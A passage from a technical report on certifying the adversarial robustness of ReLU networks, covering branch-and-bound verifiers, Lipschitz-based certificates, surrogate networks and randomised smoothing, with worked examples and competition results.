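In the running example, the linear bound of 4 − 5ε fails at ε = 0.85. Splitting h2 gives two cases, both valid for ε between 0.5 and 1:

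- If h2 is off, the margin is 2 + x1, which is at least 2 − ε.
- If h2 is on, the margin is 6 − 3x1 − 4x2, which is at least 6 − 7ε.

At ε = 0.85 the two bounds are 1.15 and 0.05. Both are positive and the cases cover the whole square, so this radius is safe. At ε = 0.9 the "on" case gives a bound of −0.3 at the corner (0.9, 0.9). Running the network there confirms a margin of −0.3, so the corner is a counterexample. The "on" bound, 6 − 7ε, reaches zero at ε = 6/7, so one split is enough to find the exact ℓ∞ radius of 6/7.

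Larger networks usually need more than one split. The verifier discards each case with a positive bound and splits another ReLU in each remaining case, until no cases remain or it finds a counterexample. With k unstable ReLUs there can be up to 2^k cases, but a positive bound after only a few splits rules out all the cases that further splits would create. Bisection over ε then finds the radius, as it does for the linear bounds, but here every counterexample also gives a true upper limit on the radius.

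Splitting adds constraints that plain backward substitution does not use. In the earlier example, two ReLUs both receive t, between −1 and 1, and one output is subtracted from the other. When the first is on and the second is off, the difference is t. Plain backward substitution minimizes t over the whole interval and gets −1, but this case requires t ≥ 0, so the true minimum is 0.

β-CROWN, a 2021 extension of CROWN, builds such conditions into the bound. Where t ≥ 0, the expression t − βt is never larger than t for any β ≥ 0. Its minimum over the whole interval is therefore a valid lower bound for the case, and with β = 1 that minimum is 0, the exact value. The method does the same for every split: it subtracts β times the pre-activation if the ReLU is on and adds it if the ReLU is off. It then adjusts all the β values by gradient steps. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the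 program can stop adjusting at any time. The calculation remains a backward substitution, and a graphics processor can run it on many cases at once.

A verifier can also split the input set. Cutting the square in the running example into smaller rectangles narrows the range of every pre-activation, which makes some ReLUs stable. This works well when the network has few inputs, but halving the range of each of 5,000 ECG samples would produce 2^5000 boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

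Reluplex belongs to an older line of work, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with an arithmetic solver. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input. It then repairs the mismatch, and splits the ReLU into cases only if repeated repairs fail. NeuralSAT, a current SMT-based tool, adds clause learning. When a combination of splits has no solution, it records the conflict and avoids that combination in the rest of the search.

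Recent work tries to extract more information from each bound before splitting again. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input set. In the running example at ε = 0.85, the linear bound is g ≥ 0.6 + 0.176x1 − 0.824x2. It is positive wherever x2 is below 0.546, so any violation must lie in the strip above that line. On this strip, the second pre-activation runs from −1.30 to 0.7 instead of from −2.7 to 0.7. Recomputing the bound with the narrower range gives 0.05, which certifies the radius without splitting. α,β-CROWN includes the technique, and its developers report that clipping cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half for networks that certify the stability of control systems.

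### The min–max form

The running example can also be written as one formula that holds everywhere:

g = max( min(1, 5 − 4x1 − 4x2), min(2 + x1, 6 − 3x1 − 4x2) ).

The four affine functions come from the table of regions. Each minimum covers the two states of h2, which has a negative weight in the margin, and the maximum covers the two states of h1, which has a positive weight. Every continuous piecewise-linear function has a form like this, so the formula is an exact surrogate for the network, without ReLUs or a list of regions.

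The margin is zero or negative exactly when both minima are. In the first minimum, 1 is never negative, so 4x1 + 4x2 ≥ 5 must hold. In the second, either x1 ≤ −2 or 3x1 + 4x2 ≥ 6. This leaves two convex problems:

| Conditions | ℓ∞ distance from (0, 0) | ℓ2 distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x1 + 4x2 ≥ 5 and x1 ≤ −2 | 3.25 | 3.82 |
| 4x1 + 4x2 ≥ 5 and 3x1 + 4x2 ≥ 6 | 6/7 | 1.2 |

The smaller distance in each column is the exact radius. Swapping the order of the operations reduces the work further. The same function equals

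g = min( max(1, 2 + x1), max(5 − 4x1 − 4x2, 6 − 3x1 − 4x2) ).

g is zero or negative when at least one of the maxima is zero or negative. The first maximum is always at least 1, so only the second condition in the table remains.

Once derived, the formula applies to every input. At (1, 1), where the network predicts B, the nearest point with g ≥ 0 satisfies either 4x1 + 4x2 ≤ 5 or 3x1 + 4x2 ≤ 6. The closest points satisfying these inequalities are at ℓ∞ distances of 3/8 and 1/7, respectively. The smaller distance, 1/7, is the exact radius found earlier from the affine model.

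The number of pieces limits the method. For a network with one hidden layer, the construction above produces one affine function for each on/off pattern, or up to about a million for 20 ReLUs. In the second form, only the ReLUs with negative weights increase the number of convex problems, because a sum of ReLUs with positive weights is already convex. But with 500 negative weights, there can be up to 2^500 problems. Deeper networks mix the signs from layer to layer, which makes this saving hard to exploit. Many terms may be redundant, but identifying them takes additional computation.

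The maximum-of-minima form is practical when the designer builds the network that way from the start, as in Two-Level Lattice networks. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed a set of these networks as a competition benchmark, citing fast verification algorithms for the design. The benchmark networks have two inputs and 8 to 64 affine functions. When written as ordinary fully connected ReLU networks so that general tools can read them, they have between 17,000 and 67 million parameters, many of them zero.

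### What solvers can do now

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, began in 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the sixth edition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table shows how the top six tools performed on that edition's 16 main benchmarks, under the stricter rule for accepting counterexamples.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
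|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 |

The seventh tool, SobolBox, searches for violations at sample points and, if it finds none, declares the property true without proof. It gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers, or 437 when the organisers allowed a tiny numerical tolerance in counterexamples. Samples can miss a violation, a weakness shared by the sampled slope estimates discussed earlier.

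Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools increasingly combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming, with its own bounds as the limits l and u. According to Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won every edition of the competition from 2021 to 2025.

The benchmarks give an idea of the sizes that tools attempt:

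| Benchmark | Inputs | Network | Time limit per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 ReLUs in 6 layers | 116 s |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | One hidden layer of 128 ReLUs | 20 s |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | Residual, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks. At the time, verification took between seconds and days, and some instances never finished. Another benchmark, outside the main ranking, uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, so an instance's difficulty depends on more than the parameter count.

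The number of solved instances does not show what share of ordinary inputs could be solved. For the photographs, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could already certify, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample. However, the networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to certify than ordinary networks.

The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs on the difficulty of verification. It contains networks that have been rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The rewriting leaves the exact radius unchanged but makes the property harder to verify. A long running time may therefore result from how a network is written rather than from any weakness in its predictions.

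The benchmark closest to an ECG or EEG recording comes from Collins Aerospace. Its convolutional networks have 400 to 800 inputs and estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings over time. The robustness properties allow only 2 to 16 of those inputs to change, by 5% to 40%. Certifying robustness to changes in all 5,000 samples of an ECG lead is a much larger problem.

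Exact verification still takes too much computation for many uses. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that hard properties often remain infeasible to verify within reasonable computing budgets. When they compared many training settings, they searched with an incomplete method that takes little computation and used complete verification only for the final assessment.

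### Choosing a route

Before starting any solver, it is worth computing d_B and d_D, running an attack, and applying the linear bounds. If d_D ≤ d_B, the exact radius is already known. If the bounds certify a radius close to the size of the smallest successful attack, closing the remaining gap may not be worth hours of computation.

Branch and bound with a tool such as α,β-CROWN is the first choice for deciding whether a fixed ℓ∞ radius is safe on a network of realistic size. The number of unstable ReLUs at that radius indicates how hard the problem will be. In the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues, networks averaging 50 to 120 unstable ReLUs posed no difficulty, while those with 300 to 550 had between almost none and 16% of cases left undecided. If the count is in the thousands and the linear bound is far below zero, more solver time is unlikely to help.

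Mixed-integer programming suits small networks when the user wants the exact minimum perturbation and the input that attains it. It can also handle further linear constraints on the perturbation, such as a limit on the total change across a group of samples. Long inputs add fairly little difficulty, because each sample adds only a continuous variable and no new cases.

GeoCert and LayerCert make sense for networks of up to about a hundred neurons, particularly in ℓ2 or when a steadily rising lower bound is useful. For an ECG lead, each facet would require an optimisation over 5,000 variables, and a single region can have as many facets as the network has hidden neurons. The min–max form is worth deriving for a network with very few ReLUs that will be queried many times, or for one built as a lattice.

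Every recording in a test set should have the same time limit, and timeouts should count as uncertified. The recordings that time out probably include many whose exact radius is close to the tested one, so leaving them out would overstate the certified accuracy.

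## Certifying with a Lipschitz constant

Exact solvers can spend minutes or hours on a single input. A Lipschitz certificate takes one forward pass per input, because the difficult part, bounding how steep the network can be, is done once for all inputs. The certified radius is usually smaller than the one an exact solver would find. Radii in this section use the ℓ2 norm unless stated otherwise.

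### From a steepness limit to a radius

The discussion of sampled slopes divided the margin by the steepest slope in a ball. A global Lipschitz constant L of the margin holds everywhere: |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. A perturbation of size ε then moves the margin by at most L·ε, and the certified radius no longer needs a cap at the edge of a ball:

g(x)/L.

An L that is too large makes the radius smaller but keeps it sound. An L that is too small can make it wrong.

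The product L·ε bounds how far the output can move, and certifying a prediction requires comparing that bound with the margin. In the running example, L = 4√2 ≈ 5.66 is valid everywhere, so a perturbation of size 0.3 moves the margin by at most 1.70. At (0, 0) the margin is 2, so the prediction is safe. At (1, 1) the margin is 1, which is too small for the bound to certify the prediction. The exact radius there is 0.2, so a perturbation of size 0.3 can change the prediction. Dividing every score by 1,000 would shrink both the movement and the margin a thousandfold, without making any prediction more robust. A later section covers an audit of EEG classifiers that relied on a movement bound of this kind.

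A large margin is also little evidence of robustness without the Lipschitz constant L. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin of an ordinary residual network around one colour photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of 0.24 at the same photograph.

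Some Lipschitz constants apply to the whole vector of class scores instead of the margin. When that vector moves by a distance s, one score can rise while another falls, so their difference can change by up to √2·s in ℓ2 or 2s in ℓ∞. Brau and colleagues therefore divide the margin by √2·L or 2L, respectively. In the running example, the two scores, 1 + h1 and 4·h2, have a joint ℓ2 constant of 5.70, which gives a radius of 0.248 at (0, 0). Bounding the margin directly gives a larger radius of 0.354.

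### Where the radius is lost

The simplest valid L is the product of the layers' norms. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. In the running example, the first layer has norm 1.618 and the output weights (1, −4) have norm √17 ≈ 4.123, so the product is 6.67.

| Constant used | L | Radius at (0, 0) | Radius at (1, 1) |
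|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 6.67 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Exact, over all inputs | 5.66 | 0.354 | 0.177 |
| Exact, within distance 1 of the input | 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Exact radius | – | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The product is too large because the two layers respond most to different directions. The first layer stretches most when the pre-activations of h1 and h2 rise together, while the margin responds most when h1 falls and h2 rises. With both ReLUs on, a unit step in the direction the first layer stretches most changes the margin by at most 4.65, far less than 6.67. Errors like this multiply with depth. If each of ten stages added an overestimate of 18%, the amount by which 6.67 exceeds 5.66, the product would be more than five times too large.

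The exact global constant, 5.66, is the slope in the wedge where h1 is off and h2 is on. That wedge is at least 2.24 from (0, 0), well beyond the exact radius, so its slope doesn't affect the radius at that point. Within distance 1 of (0, 0), the steepest slope is 5.

The largest loss at (0, 0), from 1.2 to 0.4, remains even with the exact local constant. The certificate allows for a margin that falls by 5 per unit of distance from the start. On the way to the nearest tie, however, the margin rises from 2 to 2.43 over the first 0.714, then falls at that rate. Using a separate constant for each distance recovers part of the loss. The slope has length 1 up to the diagonal at 0.707 and at most 5 beyond it, which certifies 0.707 + (2 − 0.707)/5 ≈ 0.966. Fast-Lin's linear bounds certify more, 1.10. At (1, 1) the slope is 5 all the way to the decision boundary, so the local certificate is exact.

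With a local constant, the certified radius still cannot exceed the radius R of the ball. Shrinking the ball around (0, 0) to R = 0.707 reduces L to 1 and gives a certified radius of 0.707, the same as the region certificate.

### Computing the constant

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) computes the local constant exactly with a mixed-integer program called LipMIP. As in the exact solvers, each ReLU gets a 0/1 variable for whether it is on or off. The program also encodes back-propagation, where each of these variables multiplies the gradient passing back through its ReLU. LipMIP handles the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound.

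Computing the exact Lipschitz constant can take exponential time. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Jordan and Dimakis prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. They also warn that software can return wrong slopes at region boundaries. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at zero. They prove that this kind of error does not occur for almost all choices of weights.

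In ℓ2 the standard tool is LipSDP, a semidefinite program (a convex problem whose unknowns form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues). It uses one fact about each ReLU: when its input changes by Δz, its output changes by Δh, which lies between 0 and Δz. The product Δh(Δz − Δh) is therefore never negative. LipSDP searches for weights on these products that prove the smallest possible L. For the running example the weights 16 and 32 work:

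(Δh1 − 4Δh2)² + 16Δh1(Δz1 − Δh1) + 32Δh2(Δz2 − Δh2) ≤ 32‖Δx‖².

The first term is the squared change in the margin, and the other two terms on the left cannot be negative. The margin therefore changes by at most √32 = 4√2 per unit of input change, which is the exact global Lipschitz constant. On larger networks LipSDP usually gives only an upper bound.

Restricting the inputs to a ball tightens the bound. Within distance 1 of (0, 0), h1 stays on, so its output changes by exactly Δz1. With that condition, the program returns a bound of 5. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, narrow every neuron's slope range in this way. They also replace the large program with a chain of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows linearly with depth. As the ball shrinks, their upper bounds approach the slope at its centre. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant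 Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, add a test that can confirm such a bound is exact, though they call the full programs intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs.

For ℓ∞, *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) applies linear bounds to the slopes instead of the outputs, and reports much shorter running times than the exact mixed-integer method. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) points out that these bounds become uninformative when the ball is large.

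### A corner that no such certificate can follow

A better Lipschitz constant does not always close the gap. Leino (2023) proves in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that piecewise linearity itself loosens the certificate. The proof uses a classifier with margin max(x1, x2), whose decision boundary consists of the negative halves of the two axes and has a right-angled corner at the origin.

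At (3, 4) the margin is 4. The slope has length 1 everywhere, so L = 1 and the certificate is 4. The nearest point of the boundary is the origin, at distance 5, so the exact radius is 5.

In the upper right quadrant, the points at distance 5 from the boundary form a quarter circle. The points with a certificate of 5 form a square corner along the lines x1 = 5 and x2 = 5. Points between the arc and the square corner are robust at radius 5, but the certificate does not establish this.

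The theorem covers every certifier that Leino calls piecewise-linear limited. On a piecewise-linear network, the points that such a certifier only just accepts at a given radius form a surface made of flat pieces. Lipschitz certificates with a global constant qualify because those points satisfy g = L·ε, and the level sets of a piecewise-linear g are made of flat pieces. The region certificate of Croce and colleagues also qualifies.

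This theorem uses a weaker definition of "complete" than the rest of the report. Here, a certifier is complete if, for every decision boundary the networks can express, at least one network with that boundary lets the certifier accept exactly the robust points. Even under this definition, no piecewise-linear limited certifier is complete on piecewise-linear networks, because flat pieces cannot reproduce the arc. Rewriting the network without moving its boundary therefore cannot remove all of the loss. A separate theorem extends the result to certificates that use the exact local constant.

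Both theorems depend on the norm. In ℓ∞, the points at a fixed distance from this boundary do form a square corner, and at (3, 4) the certificate and the exact radius are both 4.

Fast-Lin does not have this limitation on this corner, although Leino suggests, without proof, that it is limited in the same way. The margin equals x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), and a(x2 − x1) is a valid lower line for the ReLU for any a between 0 and 1. With a = 4/7, the margin is at least (3x1 + 4x2)/7. This function equals 25/7 at (3, 4) and has a gradient of length 5/7, so it certifies the exact radius, 5. Tuning a for each input reproduces the whole arc, and even Fast-Lin's fixed choice gives 5.00 at this point. Linear bounds can follow the curve because they use a different linear function for each input, while a Lipschitz certificate has to use the network's own level sets.

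### Extra capacity or smoother functions

More linear pieces can round off the corner. The margin max(x1, x2, 0.6x1 + 0.8x2) has the same decision boundary and Lipschitz constant. The exact radius is 5 at both (3, 4) and (4, 3), and this margin gives 5 at the first and 4.8 at the second. Taking the maximum of seven linear functions, with gradients of length 1 spaced 15 degrees apart, brings every certificate in the quadrant within 1% of the exact radius.

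Leino generated two classes of points separated by a right-angled boundary, with every point just far enough from it to be robust. Two hidden neurons can represent this boundary. A trained network with 20 neurons certified more points than the two-neuron network, but only a network with 200 certified nearly all of them. These results come from trained networks with one hidden layer, so they do not establish that certification requires 100 times the minimum number of neurons. The smaller networks also tended to blunt the boundary's corner, so the limitation can appear as a poorer fit to the data instead of as robust points without a certificate.

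Lipschitz certificates could reject more robust points near corners in high dimensions. Leino considers d perpendicular flat pieces that meet at a point, and a cube of side ε opposite the corner. A Lipschitz certificate whose level sets run parallel to the pieces rejects the whole cube at radius ε. But only 79% of the cube is actually closer than ε to the boundary for d = 2, and only 0.25% for d = 10. The furthest rejected point is √d·ε from the boundary. How often such corners occur near real data is unknown. Leino also warns that training rounds the level sets only where training points require it, so a robust test point near another corner may go uncertified.

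To get around this limitation, Leino proposes giving up piecewise linearity. If a network may be any function with a finite Lipschitz constant, the certificate is complete. The proof sets the predicted class's score to the distance from the decision boundary and all other scores to zero. The margin then has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals the exact radius. Near the corner, this distance is √(x1² + x2²), which is 5 at (3, 4). No network can easily compute such distances in general, so in practice Leino proposes designing smooth activations that still preserve the gradient norm.

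### Networks with a built-in constant

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that the product of layer norms becomes a meaningful bound for the whole network when each layer preserves the length of slopes. Otherwise, the product can overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, the function |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) has constant 1, but its two layers each have norm √2, so their product is 2. An activation that computes |t| directly has constant 1 and avoids this overestimate. Orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, avoid it in the linear layers.

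Researchers build such 1-Lipschitz networks in three ways, according to Brau and colleagues:

- A penalty pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonality during training, but does not guarantee it.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into matrices that never stretch a vector.
- The optimiser moves only through the set of orthogonal matrices.

The training loss also has to penalize margins below √2·ε, where ε is the target radius, because knowing the Lipschitz constant does not make the margins large.

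Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take the third route in *LipNeXt*. Their network mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one step sideways, up or down. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

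The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 beside those of three earlier 1-Lipschitz designs. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and, in the last three columns, also certifies. A radius of 36/255 corresponds to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
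|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT (2022) | 18 million | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

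In 2023 Leino described certified accuracy on this dataset as stuck at about 60%. Much of the progress since then has come from more training data. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at the smallest radius by 7.7 points without enlarging the network. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

Results are weaker on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The largest LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, classifies 57.0% of the images correctly and certifies 41.2% at 36/255. BRONet certifies 40.7% with 86 million parameters, but its training included generated images, which LipNeXt did not use here. At a radius of 1, a LipNeXt of the same size trained for that radius certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network, LiResNet.

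Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so transformers need redesigned layers. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a shift-based vision transformer and reports 63.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 63.0% of an older convolutional network in the same comparison.

These figures bound part of the loss from loose certificates, because the true share of correct and robust predictions cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. For the best network in the table, at most 11% of images can be correctly classified and robust but lack a certificate at 36/255, and at most 37% at 108/255. The bound excludes images that the network misclassifies because its level sets have too few pieces to fit them.

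Larger networks certify more images, as the capacity argument predicts, but mainly because they classify more of them correctly. When Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt fourfold on 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%. The certified share of correctly classified images therefore hardly changed, rising from 57% to 58%.

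LipNeXt is also not a clean test of the proposal for smoother functions. Its activation is piecewise linear, but its last pooling step takes the square root of a sum of squares, the operation that gives 5 at (3, 4). The experiments compare activations, shifts and padding, but they do not compare this pooling step with a piecewise-linear one.

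## Certifying a simplified stand-in for the network

Another way to avoid analysing a large network is to certify a surrogate, a simpler function such as a smaller network or a polynomial. The surrogate's certified radius applies to the network only if there is a proven limit on how much their outputs can differ. Some surrogates have such a limit by construction, others have one that holds with a stated probability, and many have none.

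### When a surrogate's certificate carries over

Let ĝ be the surrogate's margin for the class that the network predicts at x, and let η(r) be a number for which

g ≥ ĝ − η(r) throughout the ball of radius r around x.

If ĝ is larger than η(r) everywhere in the ball, g is positive there and r is a certified radius for the network. This requires η(r) to be at least as large as the surrogate's worst overestimate of the margin anywhere in the ball; the average error is not enough. Underestimates make the certified radius smaller but keep it sound.

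In the running example at (0, 0), the local affine model ĝ = 2 + x1 can serve as the surrogate. Without an error term, it certifies only the ℓ2 distance to the diagonal region boundary, 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Beyond the diagonal, h2 is at most √2·r − 1 and has weight −4, so the model's margin is too high by at most 4(√2·r − 1). To the left of x1 = −1 the model is too low, which is harmless. The lowest value of 2 + x1 in the disc is 2 − r, so r is safe while

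2 − r − 4(√2·r − 1) > 0,

which holds up to about 0.901. The exact radius is 1.2.

The rest is lost because the surrogate is lowest at (−r, 0), while its error is largest in the direction of (1, 1). Interval bounds lose accuracy in the same way, and in ℓ∞ this calculation gives exactly the interval result, 6 − 9r. An error bound that varies with position would avoid the loss, but subtracting the actual error from 2 + x1 gives the network's own next affine piece, so the problem is no simpler than before.

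If the surrogate is piecewise linear, g − ĝ is too, and the linear bounds or exact solvers from earlier sections can find η(r). On a single ball, this takes about as much work as certifying g directly. A surrogate therefore saves computation mainly when one error limit applies to many inputs, or when its construction guarantees the limit. A user can also deploy the surrogate itself, as with the verification-friendly networks in a later section, which removes the need for an error term.

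### Merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) builds a smaller network whose output bounds the original's from one side at every input. When this method is applied to the margin, the smaller network's margin never exceeds g, so η is zero and every radius certified for the smaller network is also certified for the original.

The merging rule depends on what a neuron does to the margin. For two ReLUs in the same layer that both lower the margin when their outputs rise, it works as follows:

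- The merged neuron's outgoing weight is the sum of the two outgoing weights.
- Each incoming weight, and the bias, is the larger of the two originals.

The merged neuron's output is then at least as large as either original output, so it lowers the margin at least as much as the two neurons did together. For two neurons that raise the margin, the rule takes the smaller incoming weights instead. The argument requires nonnegative incoming values. ReLU outputs are nonnegative, and first-layer inputs can be made so by shifting them and adjusting the biases.

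In a deep network, one neuron may raise the margin along one path and lower it along another. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a preparatory step that splits neurons so that each resulting neuron falls into a single category. This makes the network larger without changing its output. Merging pairs from the same category then usually makes it much smaller than the original.

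Suppose, for example, that a network has the margin

1 + ReLU(x1 + 1) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.2).

The last two ReLUs both lower the margin. Merging them sums their outgoing weights to get −4 and keeps the larger bias, −1. The resulting network is the running example. Its exact ℓ2 radius of 1.2 at (0, 0) is therefore a certified radius for the larger network, whose exact radius is 1.28.

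A counterexample on the merged network settles nothing by itself, because the original may still predict the right class there. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement deals with this in a loop:

1. Run a verifier on the merged network. If it proves the radius safe, the radius is safe for the original too.
2. Otherwise, run the original network on the counterexample. If the prediction changes there as well, the radius is unsafe.
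3. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious. Undo some of the merges, using the counterexample as a guide, and return to step 1.

At radius 1.25, the merged network in the example has a margin of −0.25 at (0.75, 1), but the larger network's margin there is 0.15. Undoing the merge restores the larger network, whose lowest margin in the disc is 0.15, so the radius of 1.25 is safe.

The 2019 framework guarantees that undoing merges never makes the bound worse, but the bound can start out very loose. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the merged network's output is an upper bound on the original's. At the input (3, 1), the original network outputs −6, the merged network outputs 6, and a partly refined network outputs 1. The verifier would have to refine the merged network at least once to prove that the original's output stays below 2.

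According to *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), applying the same merges in a different order can produce a different network, so its method records which merges depend on which and restricts the order in which it undoes them. In the worst case, the loop undoes every merge, and the solver has to verify the original network after spending time on the failed attempts. The whole loop is complete if the verifier in step 1 is complete.

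CORA, which came fourth in the 2025 competition table, can compute bounds for every neuron over one input set and merge neurons with similar bounds. It does this so that the next layer's possible outputs include all those of the original. The merged network is valid only for that input set, so each input set needs its own. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds a proof that the merged network over-approximates the original. Together with a proof for the merged network, this lets a user check the result without trusting the program that did the merging.

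### Predicting the radius of a smoothed classifier

A surrogate can also learn to predict the result of a certification method. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, apply this to randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Let p be the probability that the original network predicts the winning class when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate. If p is above 1/2, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

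R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

There is no formula for p, so a program estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies. For one large photograph, the standard procedure used up to 100,000 copies and took about 110 seconds on an older graphics card. RRISE replaces this sampling with one forward pass:

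1. For each training input, run the network on 10,000 noisy copies and record the share of votes for each class.
2. Take a copy of the network and retrain its last part to predict these shares from the input without noise.
3. On a separate calibration set, measure how far the predicted top share q exceeds a statistical lower limit on the true probability of that class. Choose an offset δ that covers a chosen fraction of these excesses.
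4. For a new input, use q − δ in place of p. If it is above 1/2, report the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(q − δ).

For example, if q is 0.9 and δ is 0.05, the reported radius is 0.26 instead of 0.32. The offset δ has the same role as η, but it only has to cover the error at the input itself, because the smoothing theorem extends the guarantee from there to the whole ball.

Park and colleagues prove that if the reported radius is positive, then with probability at least 1 − β − γ, the surrogate's prediction at the input matches the smoothed classifier's and the smoothed classifier keeps that prediction throughout the ball. Here β is the chance that the statistical lower limit is wrong, and γ is the share of calibration excesses that δ may leave uncovered.

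The main experiments set β + γ to 0.25 and used the same 25% error allowance for the sampling method. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly and certified with any positive radius. The last column gives the number of certified images after which RRISE, including its training, needs less total computation than sampling.

| Dataset | 10,000 noisy copies | RRISE | Break-even |
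|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.63 | 87.44 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88 | 70.26 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75 | 33.91 | 50,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98 | 27.43 | 100,000 |

Sampling methods that stop early on easy images are harder to beat, and RRISE needs roughly 180,000 to 210,000 images to catch up with them on CIFAR-10. An earlier learned surrogate certified only 17.76% on CIFAR-100, even with the same calibration added. Park and colleagues attribute this to its training loss, which gives biased gradients when the vote shares come from a finite sample. But that surrogate started from random weights, while RRISE started from the trained network, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

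A 25% failure allowance is very large for a certificate, since randomised smoothing commonly uses 0.1%. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so the failures could occur mainly among inputs that receive a positive radius, or in a rare class such as an uncommon arrhythmia. It also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and recordings from a different hospital's recorder might not. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring or recalibration for such shifts. They tested only images.

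The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, but the predictions in use come from the surrogate. If an attacker alters an input within the certified radius, the smoothed classifier would still predict the original class, but the surrogate might not. An attacker can search for inputs that the surrogate gets wrong, and the calibration set contains no such inputs. A user who expects attacks would therefore still need to run the smoothed classifier.

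### A polynomial fitted to heartbeats

*Newton-Puiseux Analysis for Interpretability and Calibration of Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (Migus, 2025) fits a polynomial to a network's outputs near one input and uses it to predict where the class will change. The networks' inputs, weights and hidden values are complex numbers, which suits signals whose phase carries information.

The ECG experiment uses the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database and separates normal beats from premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Each beat consists of 128 samples from each of two leads. A Hilbert transform gives every sample an imaginary part, and the program reduces the resulting 256 complex values to two: their average and the average step from one value to the next. The intermediate values cancel when the steps are added, so the second number depends only on the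 first and last values. All perturbations are changes to these two complex numbers (four real ones), and their sizes are not in millivolts.

For a beat on which the two class probabilities are nearly equal, the analysis proceeds as follows:

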